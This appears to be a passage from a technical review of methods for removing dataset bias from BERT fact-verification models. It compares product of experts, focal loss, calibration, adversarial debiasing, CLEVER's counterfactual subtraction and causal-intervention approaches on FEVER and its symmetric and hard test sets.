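Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report that a product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs by almost ten points, from 56.5% without debiasing to 66.3%, while focal loss raised it to 64.0%. On FEVER's development set, the product of experts raised accuracy slightly, from 86.0% to 86.5%, but focal loss lowered it to 83.1%.

The gain was smaller in later experiments. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, rebuilt both methods and trained each model five times from different random starting points. On the symmetric pairs, BERT without debiasing averaged 56.0%, the product of experts 61.9% and focal loss 62.1%. The standard deviations were between 1.6 and 2.0 points, so neither method was clearly better than the other. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty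 Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, also averaged five runs and found that a product of experts raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs from 56.5% to 62.0% but lowered it by 3.1 points on FEVER's development set.

The original paper does not report how much its FEVER results varied between runs, so its ten-point gain may partly reflect a lucky run or different training settings. A gain of about six points is a safer estimate, though it depends on the version of the symmetric set. On the second version, Xiong and colleagues found a gain of only two points, from 63.9% to 65.9%.

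### Calibrating the claim-only model

Xiong and colleagues argue that product of experts and similar methods would work better if the claim-only model's probabilities were more accurate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives REFUTES a probability of 0.9, that label should be correct about 90% of the time. Two claim-only models can choose the same labels, and so have the same accuracy, but differ widely in calibration.

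The reason calibration matters comes from the theory behind the product. Call the biased features of an example the cue, and the features that properly determine its verdict the signal. If the cue and the signal are independent among examples with the same label, then

P(label | cue and signal) ∝ P(label | cue) · P(label | signal) / P(label)

If the labels are equally common, the last term makes no difference. Training pushes the product of the two models towards the left-hand side. If the claim-only model supplies exactly P(label | cue), the main model has to learn P(label | signal), which is what a verifier should use. The independence assumption is questionable in fact-checking, because a phrase like "did not" is both a cue and part of the meaning that the verifier has to compare with the evidence.

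If the claim-only model is inaccurate, the main model learns the wrong probabilities. Suppose the cue alone makes REFUTES 70% likely and the signal alone makes it 60% likely. Together they make it about 78% likely. If the claim-only model correctly gives REFUTES 0.7, dividing out its prediction leaves the main model with the signal's 60%. If the claim-only model is overconfident and gives REFUTES 0.9, the main model gives it only 28% and answers SUPPORTS, so debiasing turns a right answer into a wrong one. An underconfident claim-only model leaves some of the bias in place.

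For two labels, Xiong and colleagues prove that once the calibration error passes a threshold, further increases make the debiased model agree less often with the verdict that the signal alone would give. They also prove that debiasing reverses the best prediction on ordinary data exactly when the claim-only model gives the predicted label a higher probability than the full input justifies. This happens in the overconfident example above, where the claim-only model gives the label a probability of 0.9 but the full input justifies only 0.78.

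Their remedy is to calibrate the claim-only model before training the main one, and they tried two standard methods. Temperature scaling divides the claim-only model's raw scores by a single learned number before converting them to probabilities, which changes the model's confidence but not the predicted label. A Dirichlet calibrator applies a learned linear transformation to the logarithms of the probabilities and can also change the predicted label. On FEVER, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error only from 7.11 to 6.23, while the Dirichlet calibrator reduced it to 1.73. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

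| Verifier | FEVER development set | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 87.1% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| Product of experts | 84.0% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| With temperature scaling | 82.0% | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| With Dirichlet calibration | 87.1% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Dirichlet calibration also improved the three other weighting methods tested, by 1.7 to 3.4 points on the first symmetric set. But better calibration may not explain the whole gain, because the Dirichlet calibrator also made the claim-only models more accurate. Temperature scaling, which leaves accuracy unchanged, is a cleaner test of the effect of calibration, but it gained only 1.3 points and barely improved calibration.

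Xiong and colleagues point out that the labels have different proportions in FEVER's training and development sets, which can favour the Dirichlet version. The return to 87.1% on FEVER therefore does not show that debiasing no longer lowers performance there either.

### What a claim-only model has to get right

The case for using a claim-only model to set the weights depends on three premises:

- The developers know the bias in advance.
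- A claim-only model captures that bias.
- Examples that the claim-only model gets right have little else to teach the verifier.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires knowing the bias, and their experiments on natural language inference show why this matters. The training data has two known shortcuts: wording in the second sentence that gives away the label, much like "did not" in FEVER, and assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. A product of experts aimed at the wording shortcut gained 1.7 points on the wording test but lost 1.5 on the shared-words test. When aimed at shared words, it gained only 0.4 points on the wording test but 4.4 on the shared-words test. Using both bias models gained 1.1 and 6.2 points, respectively. A developer can therefore defend against several biases together, but protection against one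 does not reliably carry over to another.

Other researchers replace the claim-only model with a deliberately weak one, which may be very small or trained on very few examples. They expect a weak model to learn the easy shortcuts first, so the examples it gets right are probably biased, and the researchers don't have to specify the bias themselves. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, focal loss with a small model called TinyBERT reached 62.2% on the symmetric pairs, about the same as with a claim-only model. The TinyBERT result varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. A weak model may also get an example right because the evidence repeats the claim almost word for word, so an easy example is not necessarily biased.

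*IBADR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a weak model to guide the creation of new examples. The weak model is trained on only 500 FEVER examples, and the training data is sorted into five groups by how confidently it predicts the correct label. A text generator learns the characteristics of each group, then writes new examples like those in the less biased groups. Repeating this five times expanded the training set from 243,000 to 607,000 examples. BERT then reached 70.0% on the first symmetric set and 89.6% on FEVER's development set, compared with 56.5% and 87.1% without the new examples. Adding a product of experts raised the symmetric score by only another point.

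The generator could also introduce new cues. When Wang and colleagues asked only for the least biased kind of example, the generator kept producing pairs in which one sentence simply negated the other with "not". In response, they also drew on the second least biased group and updated the weak model in every round.

A claim-only model cannot capture bias from cues in the evidence, because it never sees the evidence. It also learns more than wording. If it rejects the Telemundo claim from stored knowledge, that example loses weight just as one with "did not" does. This may be useful, because it discourages the verifier from answering from memory, but it means the weights do not measure a single, well-defined bias.

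### Useful examples among those that lose weight

A verifier doesn't necessarily use every available cue. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2021) tested whether an ordinary BERT verifier relies on the same words as a claim-only model when both are right. Both were right on 63% of the FEVER validation examples.

For each of these examples, they deleted one word (or word fragment) at a time and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. This showed how much each word mattered to each model, and they measured how similar the two models' lists of changes were. To decide how different the lists had to be for the models to count as using different words, they had two people judge 250 examples for each combination of dataset and bias model. The similarity scores agreed closely with those judgements.

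The claim-only model and the verifier relied on clearly different words in about a third of the examples. When Amirkhani and Pilehvar replaced the claim-only model with TinyBERT, the share rose to about half. In one example, the claim-only model relied mainly on the word "only", while the verifier also used the conflict between "podcast" in the claim and "film" in the evidence. A verifier should learn to make this comparison, so giving the example less weight wastes useful training data.

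Amirkhani and Pilehvar warn that a verifier that uses different words from the claim-only model may be relying on a different bias. Their comparison also covers only words in the claim, so a verifier that correctly checks "did not" against the evidence could count as behaving like the claim-only model. The true share of useful examples could therefore be higher or lower than a third.

They suggest taking the label into account when reducing an example's weight. On FEVER, the models differed most often on SUPPORTS examples and least often on REFUTES examples, so SUPPORTS examples should perhaps lose less weight. They did not train a verifier this way, so their results do not show how much accuracy the change would recover. The objection matters more for focal loss, which reduces the first Johnson example to a hundredth of its weight, than for a product of experts, which restores some of the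 example's influence if the verifier gets it wrong.

### Bias that stays readable inside the model

A higher score on the symmetric pairs shows that a verifier's predictions have changed, but the verifier may still encode the cue. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's internal representations. They froze each trained verifier and trained a probe on its vectors for claims paired with evidence, to predict whether the claim contained one of 27 negative words, such as "not" or "never". Their compression score measures how much the vectors shorten a coded description of the answers compared with guessing, so a higher score means that the property is easier to read from the vectors.

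Negative words were easier to read from BERT after ordinary training on FEVER (a score of 2.97) than before it (1.64). Debiasing did not lower the score, which was 3.00 with a product of experts, 3.04 with focal loss and 3.31 with focal loss guided by TinyBERT. The TinyBERT-guided model was also the most accurate on the symmetric pairs.

The FEVER results are weak evidence that debiasing makes the cue easier to read. The scores varied by 0.05 to 0.10 between runs, so the first two increases could be due to chance. Across the debiased models, the correlation between readability and robustness was only 0.29. Most of the increase over the original BERT came from ordinary training. The evidence is stronger for some shortcuts in natural language inference, where correlations reached 0.76 and raising γ in focal loss made the shortcut steadily easier to read. But the correlation was negative for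 negative words in one inference dataset.

The more secure finding is that debiasing does not erase the cue. This may not be a fault, since a verifier must detect "did not" to judge the Johnson claim correctly. Mendelson and Belinkov say that such information may help a model generalise. The probe does not show whether a verifier uses negation to interpret the claim or to guess the label. But if the information remains, later training on biased data could plausibly teach the verifier to use it as a shortcut again.

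### Removing cues from both claims and evidence

Liu, Wu and colleagues propose dual adversarial debiasing, which acts directly on the verifier's internal representations and covers cues in the evidence as well as the claim. They add two small classifiers to the verifier. One tries to predict the label from the average of the claim's word vectors. The other tries to predict it from the averages for the evidence passages, taken before the verifier compares the evidence with the claim.

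Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the verifier stays fixed while the two classifiers learn to predict the label as well as they can. In the second, the classifiers stay fixed and the verifier learns to minimise

loss = L_main − α · L_claim − β · L_evidence

L_main is the verifier's ordinary loss, and the other two terms are the classifiers' losses. Because those two are subtracted, the verifier lowers its total loss by making the classifiers fail. It therefore learns word vectors that reveal little about the label on their own, but it must still reach the right verdict by comparing the claim with the evidence. The settings α and β control how strongly it suppresses each kind of cue.

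Liu, Wu and colleagues tested the method on claims from Snopes and PolitiFact, training on one site and testing on the other. DeClare, a network that weighs the words in the evidence according to the claim, had a macro-F1 of 0.533 without debiasing when trained on Snopes. Re-weighting by phrases raised this to 0.537, a product of experts to 0.547 and dual adversarial debiasing to 0.581. Dual adversarial debiasing reached 0.572 with only the claim classifier and 0.557 with only the evidence classifier, so both contributed. The gains were smaller for BERT, which rose from 0.493 to 0.533 when trained on Snopes and from 0.557 to 0.565 when trained on PolitiFact.

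Weighting methods did not help consistently. When BERT was trained on PolitiFact and tested on claims from Snopes, re-weighting lowered its score very slightly and a product of experts left it unchanged. Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest that estimates of the right weights are too unstable. The biases on these sites also come mostly from topics and events, whereas Schuster's method was designed for phrases such as "did not". Dual adversarial debiasing did better in every comparison between the two sites, but its macro-F1 of 0.58 is not far above guessing between two labels. The experiments did not include FEVER or the symmetric pairs, so it is unknown whether this method would beat a product of experts there.

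Hiding the label from the word vectors may also remove information that the verifier needs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier adversarial method for natural language inference, which tried to remove the information that let a model predict the label from one sentence. On a hard set, that method lowered InferSent's accuracy from 68.9% to 66.3%, while a product of experts raised it to 73.7%. The same risk exists in fact-checking, because the easiest way to stop a classifier from predicting the label from "did not" is to make the negation harder to detect.

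## Counterfactual inference: subtracting what the claim alone predicts

Weighting methods try to stop a verifier from learning misleading cues. In *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead let the verifier learn the cues and then remove their influence from its verdicts. Their method, CLEVER, estimates what a model would predict from the claim alone and subtracts that from what it predicts from the claim and evidence together.

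### Two models and one subtraction

CLEVER trains two separate BERT networks. One sees the claim and the evidence, and the other sees only the claim. Each has its own ordinary loss and they share no parameters, so neither affects how the other learns. At test time, each network gives every label a probability, and CLEVER computes

score(label) = P(label | claim, evidence) − α · P(label | claim)

The label with the highest score is the verdict. The number α controls how much of the claim-only prediction to remove. Xu and colleagues describe α in the text but leave it out of their printed equation and do not give its value. Their worked examples match α = 1.

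Subtraction is meant to help with claims such as "Shadowhunters did not begin its second season in March 2016". According to the evidence, the series was renewed that month and the new season started in January 2017, so the correct label is SUPPORTS. A verifier trained on FEVER may still favour REFUTES because of "did not". The claim-only model also scores REFUTES higher, so subtracting its output lowers the score for REFUTES more than the score for SUPPORTS.

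A product of experts discards its claim-only model after training, whereas CLEVER must run both networks on every claim. But developers can add CLEVER's correction to a verifier they have already trained. Xu and colleagues also applied the correction to KernelGAT, a verifier that represents the evidence as a graph, and accuracy rose on all three of their main test sets.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

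The reason for subtracting comes from a causal graph with four variables. The claim and the evidence both influence the fused information, which is whatever the model learns by comparing them, and the fused information influences the verdict. Another arrow, directly from the claim to the verdict, represents the shortcut.

Write O(c, f) for the model's output when the claim is c and the fused information is f, and use c\* and f\* for their values when the model receives no input. The definitions below adapt those of Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, who used the same idea on models that answer questions about images:

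- The total effect is O(c, f) − O(c\*, f\*), the change from having no input to having both the claim and the evidence.
- The direct effect is O(c, f\*) − O(c\*, f\*), the change the claim causes when the model cannot compare it with the evidence.
- The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, which is O(c, f) − O(c, f\*).

CLEVER subtracts the counterfactual prediction, O(c, f\*), and uses the result, the indirect effect, as its verdict. Xu and colleagues call the two networks' outputs the total and direct effects. Strictly, each effect is the output minus O(c\*, f\*), but that term cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other.

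A more serious gap is that O(c, f\*) should describe the verifier, but CLEVER takes it from a second network trained on claims without evidence. That network may depend on cues in the claim's wording much more than the verifier does, and Amirkhani and Pilehvar's word-by-word comparison suggests that the two kinds of model often differ. The subtraction removes the right amount only if the claim-only model's bias matches the verifier's. Xu and colleagues count it as an advantage that CLEVER, unlike weighting, does not assume that the two models behave alike on biased examples, but this is true only of its training.

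The image method keeps the two quantities closer together. Niu and colleagues train a question-only part, an image-only part and a joint part, and combine their scores into one answer. To get the counterfactual output, they keep the question-only score and replace the other two with a learned constant. They choose this constant to make the counterfactual prediction about as confident as the ordinary one, because otherwise one could dominate the subtraction. On a test where the usual answers to each type of question differ from those in training, one version of the method raised accuracy from 39.7% to 49.7%. On an ordinary test, accuracy barely changed, from 63.5% to 63.7%.

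### When subtraction corrects a verdict and when it spoils one

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a claim about execution by electric chair and its evidence list the same states, except that one list has Idaho where the other has Virginia. The correct label is REFUTES, but the verifier gives SUPPORTS a probability of 0.89, apparently because plain statements with "is" are usually labelled SUPPORTS in FEVER. The claim-only model gives SUPPORTS 0.98. Subtracting the claim-only probabilities from the verifier's leaves 0.89 − 0.98 = −0.09 for SUPPORTS and 0.11 − 0.02 = +0.09 for REFUTES, so CLEVER returns the correct verdict.

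The same arithmetic can reverse a correct verdict. Suppose a claim is true and its evidence supports it, but the verifier gives SUPPORTS 0.89 while the claim-only model gives it 0.95. This case is invented, but the method allows it. The table compares the two cases with another of the paper's examples, a false claim that the game developer Gray Matter was founded after 2000.

| Claim | SUPPORTS with evidence | SUPPORTS from claim alone | Score for SUPPORTS | Score for REFUTES | CLEVER's verdict | Correct verdict |
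|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric chair | 0.89 | 0.98 | −0.09 | +0.09 | REFUTES | REFUTES |
| Invented true claim | 0.89 | 0.95 | −0.06 | +0.06 | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |
| Gray Matter | 0.24 | 0.87 | −0.63 | +0.63 | REFUTES | REFUTES |

In the invented case, the evidence supports the claim, but the verifier gives SUPPORTS a slightly lower score than the claim-only model does. Two separately trained networks can easily differ by 0.06 for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The risk is greatest for claims with strong cues. If the claim-only model gives SUPPORTS 0.98, the verifier has to give it more than 0.98 for CLEVER to accept the claim, even when the evidence is conclusive.

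Xu and colleagues use the Gray Matter example to show that a product of experts got the claim wrong, which they attribute to giving such examples too little weight in training. The example does not show that subtraction helps, because the verifier's answer was already correct before the subtraction.

### Why subtraction only moves the threshold

Xu and colleagues do not make the following argument, but it follows from their equation. Suppose there are two labels. Let s be the probability of SUPPORTS with the evidence, and b the probability of SUPPORTS from the claim alone. CLEVER returns SUPPORTS when

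s − αb > (1 − s) − α(1 − b)

which simplifies to

s > ½ + α(b − ½)

An ordinary verifier returns SUPPORTS when s is above ½. CLEVER compares the same s with a threshold that depends only on the claim, and when α = 1 that threshold is b. The more a claim looks true on its own, the stronger the support it needs to pass.

CLEVER can therefore move the threshold between SUPPORTS and REFUTES, but for a fixed claim the threshold is the same whatever the evidence. If the verifier gives SUPPORTS a higher probability with passage A than with passage B, A still ranks above B after subtraction.

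In a hypothetical example, the claim-only model gives the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" a SUPPORTS probability of 0.10. The table shows invented SUPPORTS probabilities for each passage from two possible verifiers.

| Evidence | Correct verdict | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played only for the Giants | SUPPORTS | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Thirteen seasons with the Lakers | REFUTES | 0.03 | 0.08 |

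With the usual threshold of 0.5, both verifiers return REFUTES for both passages, so each is right once. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 makes the first verifier right on both, because it scores the supporting passage higher than the refuting one but is biased towards REFUTES. The second verifier scores the refuting passage higher, so no threshold can make it right on both. It has to be trained differently, since a different correction at test time would not fix the ranking.

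Probability theory also suggests when moving the threshold should help. If both models' probabilities are accurate, Bayes' rule gives

s / (1 − s) = b / (1 − b) × P(evidence | claim, SUPPORTS) / P(evidence | claim, REFUTES)

The last fraction is above one when the evidence favours SUPPORTS, which happens exactly when s is greater than b. With α = 1, CLEVER therefore picks the label the evidence favours, regardless of how likely each label was beforehand. This is the best rule when the claim alone gives no information about its label, as in a complete symmetric set, provided the evidence relates to the labels as it did in training.

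On ordinary data, however, the starting probability matters. In the electric chair example, the evidence favours REFUTES by about six to one, but the claim alone favours SUPPORTS by 49 to one. If the resulting 0.89 probability of SUPPORTS were accurate, SUPPORTS would be correct for 89 out of 100 such claims, and CLEVER would get those 89 wrong. So CLEVER should improve accuracy when the cues stop predicting the labels and reduce it when they still do.

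By the same argument, any overconfidence in the claim-only model directly affects the verdict. Xu and colleagues present CLEVER as a way to avoid the calibration problem that Xiong and colleagues found, because the claim-only output no longer affects training. But that output now sets the threshold for the verdict. If the full input makes REFUTES 78% likely, for example, a claim-only model that gives it 90% flips the verdict to SUPPORTS.

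### Results on the Symmetric and Hard sets

Xu and colleagues trained their models on FEVER without the NOT ENOUGH INFO examples, because their test sets contain only the other two labels. They ran each experiment five times from different random starting points, and the table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Symmetric | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without debiasing | 72.1% | 78.1% |
| Re-weighting by phrases | 73.4% | 78.4% |
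| Product of experts | 76.4% | 80.5% |
| Product of experts with Dirichlet calibration | 78.6% | 82.3% |
| CrossAug, which adds rewritten training examples | 78.9% | 82.2% |
| CLEVER | 84.7% | 90.2% |

CLEVER outscored BERT by 12.7 percentage points on the Symmetric set and 12.1 on the Hard set, the largest gains in the comparison. The paper reports these gains as 17.55% and 15.53%, which are relative to BERT's score. CLEVER's standard deviation was under one point on both sets. It also improved on Adversarial FEVER, but by about half as much.

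CLEVER's claim-evidence network is an ordinary BERT verifier, so the gain on the Symmetric set comes entirely from moving thresholds. This suggests undefended BERT uses evidence more than its score of 72.1% implies. Like the first verifier in the Johnson example, it often distinguishes a supporting passage from a refuting one but is biased too strongly toward one label from the start.

Part of this offset may come from label imbalance rather than wording. The training data contains 100,570 SUPPORTS examples and only 41,850 REFUTES examples, so a model with no other information about a claim should give SUPPORTS a probability of about 0.71. The Symmetric set is close to balanced, with 379 and 338 respectively. Subtracting the claim-only output corrects for the overall lean toward SUPPORTS as well as for any cues in the claim. Balancing the training labels, or using one higher threshold for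 predicting SUPPORTS on every claim, might achieve some of the same gain more simply, but Xu and colleagues do not test either.

Their Symmetric set also seems to be incomplete. It has 717 pairs, the number left after removing the 239 original FEVER pairs from the 956 that Schuster and colleagues describe. Without the originals, each original claim appears only once, with the opposite of its FEVER label, while each new claim still appears once with each label. If a claim-only model is right about 80% of the original FEVER claims, always giving the opposite of its answer would score about 60% on the 717 pairs, compared with the 50% that a complete set guarantees. The missing originals therefore favour methods that counteract the claim-only prediction, although this alone cannot explain a score of 84.7%.

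### How the Hard set favours subtraction

The Hard set contains the 3,317 of the 16,664 development examples whose labels a claim-only model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues call it unbiased because the claims contain no shortcut to the right answer. But, like other hard sets, it reverses the cues instead of removing them.

Under the threshold formula, this means that CLEVER's subtraction can correct errors but cannot introduce any, regardless of the evidence or how well the verifier uses it. The paper does not discuss this consequence either. If the correct label is SUPPORTS, the claim-only model must have given it a probability below ½, so b is below ½ and the threshold drops. If the correct label is REFUTES, b is above ½ and the threshold rises. Both shifts move the verdict towards the correct label.

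A larger α moves the threshold further. With a large enough α, the verifier no longer affects the output and CLEVER reverses the claim-only model's predictions, which would give it 100% on the Hard set without using the evidence. The 90.2% score is therefore weak support for the claim that CLEVER reasons better from evidence than the other methods. A product of experts does not have this built-in advantage, because it does not subtract a claim-only prediction at test time.

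This reasoning is exact only if the claim-only model that CLEVER subtracts was also used to select the Hard set. Xu and colleagues do not say whether it was. They used five random starting points, so in most runs the subtracted model may have differed from the one used for selection, and may have classified some Hard examples correctly. However, BERT models trained on the same claims probably make mostly the same mistakes, so the advantage should hold for most of the set. The electric chair and Gray Matter examples both come from the Hard set, and the subtracted model is confidently wrong on each.

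The label counts make the score even harder to interpret. The Hard set has 2,638 REFUTES and 679 SUPPORTS examples, so always answering REFUTES would score 79.5%, slightly more than undefended BERT.

Xu and colleagues built two more hard sets in the same way, one from MultiFC and one from FEVER claims, some of which have several pieces of evidence. CLEVER scored highest on both, beating the calibrated product of experts by about seven points on the FEVER set. The selection again favours subtraction, so these results do little to show that the advantage extends to complex or real-world claims.

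A fairer test would include the 13,347 development examples that the claim-only model gets right. Subtracting that model always moves the verdict on these examples away from the correct one. They make up 80% of the development set, so a three-point loss on them would cancel the 12-point gain on the rest.

### Accuracy on ordinary claims

The original paper does not report CLEVER's accuracy on the whole development set, but Zhang and colleagues do in *Causal Walk*. In their experiment, CLEVER scored 78.7% on FEVER, compared with 82.1% for plain BERT given the same kind of input. On FEVER claims with more than two pieces of evidence, CLEVER scored 82.5% and BERT 86.3%. The threshold argument implies such losses on data in which the cues still work.

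The exact size of the loss is less certain. Zhang and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of three, with a smaller batch size and learning rate. Longer training often makes networks overconfident, which could make the subtraction larger. Zhang and colleagues also report a single figure for each method, without the variation between runs. *MuPlon* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2025) has the same CLEVER and BERT figures after rounding, so it does not appear to be a second independent test.

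On PolitiHop, CLEVER and BERT both scored 76.0%. CLEVER scored 1.5 points higher than BERT on each of two versions with misleading material. PolitiHop is much smaller than FEVER, and its scores change in steps of about half a point, so a 1.5-point difference amounts to only a few claims.

Xu and colleagues divide CLEVER's errors into two groups. In the first, the claim has no obvious cue, as in "Scandinavia includes the remote Norwegian islands of Svalbard and Jan Mayen". They say that the claim-only output does not represent bias in such cases, so subtracting it removes useful information. Under the threshold formula, subtraction would change nothing if the claim-only model were unsure and gave both labels 0.5. The harm occurs when the model is confident for some reason other than a cue, perhaps because BERT has stored facts about Norway.

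Niu and colleagues discuss a similar problem in answering questions about images. From the question "What color are the bananas?", a model can infer that the answer is a colour, which is useful, but it may also guess "yellow" without using the image. They argue that a good correction should keep the useful part. CLEVER's claim-only score is a single number for each label, so the method cannot subtract the effect of "did not" without also subtracting what the model has learned about geography.

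Xu and colleagues suggest correcting strongly biased claims differently from weakly biased ones, but leave this to future work. Liu, Wu and colleagues object that counterfactual inference in fake news detection applies its correction only at test time, so training cannot easily adapt it.

The second group of errors involves arithmetic or combining several facts. Subtraction helps little here, for the reason given in the threshold argument. If the verifier cannot determine from two dates which event came first, a passage that refutes the claim may look as supportive as one that confirms it.

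### When the evidence also carries cues

CLEVER's causal graph has no direct arrow from the evidence to the verdict. Xu and colleagues justify this by saying the evidence contains no obvious bias that affects the outcome. This assumption is reasonable for FEVER, because its evidence is existing Wikipedia text.

It is much less reasonable for PolitiHop, where a sentence about flagged posts recurs, or for the PolitiFact claims on which Liu, Wu and colleagues found strong cues in the evidence.

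If the evidence has a direct arrow to the verdict, CLEVER does not remove that direct effect. The claim-only model does not take the evidence as input, so its output is the same whether or not the flagged-post sentence is present. The sentence lowers the verifier's probability of SUPPORTS, and CLEVER treats the whole drop as a legitimate result of comparing the claim with the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also tested CLEVER on their symmetric versions of PolitiHop, after replacing its encoder with a graph network that handles several pieces of evidence. It scored 52.1% on one version and 53.2% on the other, where guessing gives 50%. GEAR, a graph-based verifier without debiasing, scored 51.2% and 50.9%. CLEVER may have helped so little because of cues in the evidence or because combining several sentences is difficult. Subtracting the claim-only prediction can't help much if the underlying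 verifier cannot tell which evidence supports which claim.

One could also train an evidence-only model and subtract its output. This could remove too much, because some evidence, such as a debunking article, legitimately reveals the verdict on its own. MuPlon instead subtracts an average drawn from the training set's combined claims and evidence. It scored 61.4% and 65.5% on the symmetric PolitiHop sets, but the subtraction probably does not account for most of the improvement. MuPlon also selects and weights the evidence differently, and as its equation is written, the average does not depend on the claim being checked, so subtracting it would shift every claim's scores by about the same amount.

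*Dual-Debias* (2026) tries to adapt the counterfactual correction to the bias, which CLEVER's single α cannot do, while preserving the causal information. It uses a network with two branches and a constraint based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The tests covered PolitiHop, a symmetric version of it, the Chinese fact-checking dataset CHEF, and a new symmetric version of CHEF. The abstract reports consistent improvements over existing methods in both languages but gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the method does much better than CLEVER, for which Zhang and colleagues found scores just above 50% on symmetric PolitiHop. According to the abstract, the symmetric sets remove correlations between the claims' content and their labels, so a gain on them would not by itself show that the method also handles cues in the evidence.

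## Causal intervention: adjusting for hidden causes of bias

CLEVER corrects a verifier's output after training. Causal intervention starts from how the training data was produced. It is meant to estimate how the label would depend on the input if no hidden factor, such as annotators' habits, had influenced both.

"Causal" refers here to how the data arose. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) attempts a different task, checking claims that one event caused another. It uses logical rules, which don't address spurious cues. The system finds a contradiction if, for example, the claim is that daily exercise causes muscle fatigue but exercise prevents it according to the evidence.

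### Observing an input and setting it

P(L|G) is the probability of label L among examples that have input G. P(L|do(G)) is the probability of L if someone set the input to G from outside. The two differ when a hidden factor U influences both G and L, because observing G also gives information about U.

Suppose half the claims in a dataset come from a task where annotators write false claims, and the other half from a task where they rephrase true ones.

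| | Falsifying task | Rephrasing task |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that contain "did not" | 80% | 20% |
| Claims labelled REFUTES, with or without "did not" | 90% | 10% |

Within each task, the wording makes no difference to the label. But 80% of the claims with "did not" come from the falsifying task, so P(REFUTES | "did not") is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For claims without the phrase, the probability is 0.26. A verifier trained on this data learns this 48-point difference even though the wording did not cause it.

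Back-door adjustment removes the difference by giving each value of the hidden factor its overall frequency:

P(L|do(G)) = Σ_u P(L|G, u) · P(u)

Here that is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, with or without "did not". The name comes from the path G ← U → L, which begins with an arrow pointing into G.

If the dataset records the hidden factor, weighting the examples gives the same result. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) explains this equivalence, with each example weighted by one divided by the probability of its input given the factor. Claims with "did not" get a weight of 1.25 if they come from the falsifying task and 5 if they come from the rephrasing task. The two tasks then count equally, and the weighted share labelled REFUTES is 50%. This is close to the phrase weighting of Schuster and colleagues, but it balances the hidden factor that causes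 the bias instead of the resulting link between phrases and labels.

The equivalence holds only if the recorded factor accounts for all the confounding and every kind of input occurs at every value of that factor. Most of the hidden factors in fact-checking data are unrecorded.

### Adjusting without seeing the hidden factor

Front-door adjustment does not need to observe U. It needs a mediator R that carries the whole effect of G on L and that U does not influence directly. The graph is then G → R → L, together with G ← U → L. The formula follows in three steps:

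1. G affects L only through R, so P(L|do(G)) = Σ_r P(r|do(G)) · P(L|do(r)).
2. The only other path between G and R is G ← U → L ← R. Two arrows meet at L, which makes it a collider, and a collider blocks a path unless the analyst conditions on it. Nothing therefore confounds G and R, and P(r|do(G)) = P(r|G).
3. The path R ← G ← U → L does confound R and L, but holding G fixed blocks it. Back-door adjustment with G gives P(L|do(r)) = Σ_g P(L|r, g) · P(g), where g runs over all inputs, not just the one under examination.

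In a second invented example, G is whether a claim contains "did not", which half of the claims do. R is whether comparing the claim with the evidence shows a conflict.

| | With "did not" | Without "did not" |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison finds a conflict | 60% | 40% |
| Labelled REFUTES, given a conflict | 90% | 60% |
| Labelled REFUTES, given no conflict | 40% | 10% |

In the raw data, 70% of claims with "did not" have the label REFUTES, compared with 30% of other claims. Step 3 gives a REFUTES probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 when the claim and evidence conflict, and 0.25 when they don't. The adjusted probability of REFUTES is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55 with "did not" and 0.45 without it. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 10, and the remaining 10 points exist because claims with "did not" conflict with their evidence more often.

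The same table also fits a graph with no hidden factor, in which the wording affects the label both directly and through the comparison. In that case the true effect is the full 40 points and the adjusted figure is wrong. Collecting more of the same data would not show which graph is correct, so the adjustment depends on outside reasons for believing the graph with the hidden factor.

### CICR: back-door adjustment with a stand-in for the confounder

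In *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning*, Tian, Cao and colleagues (2022) propose a method called CICR. During training, they assume that an unobserved confounder influences both the texts and their labels, and they fit the model to the back-door-adjusted probability instead of the ordinary conditional probability. At test time, they treat the remaining bias as a direct effect of the input and subtract it, much as CLEVER does.

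These methods must average over an unrecorded factor during training, so they need a substitute for it. For images, *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (2020) uses a fixed dictionary with one average feature vector per object category. The paper acknowledges that the causal role of these vectors is unverified. Some may be colliders, and adjusting for a collider creates a spurious correlation instead of removing one. *Interventional Training for Out-Of-Distribution Natural Language Understanding* (2022) looks for several unknown confounders automatically. It splits the training data into groups that differ as much as possible, then adjusts for a fine division of the data followed by a coarser one. Fact verification was one of its three test tasks.

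Averaging is also expensive, because the network would have to make a separate prediction for every value of the confounder. CICR uses a shortcut called the normalised weighted geometric mean, which averages the raw scores and converts them to probabilities once:

average of softmax(scores) ≈ softmax(average of scores)

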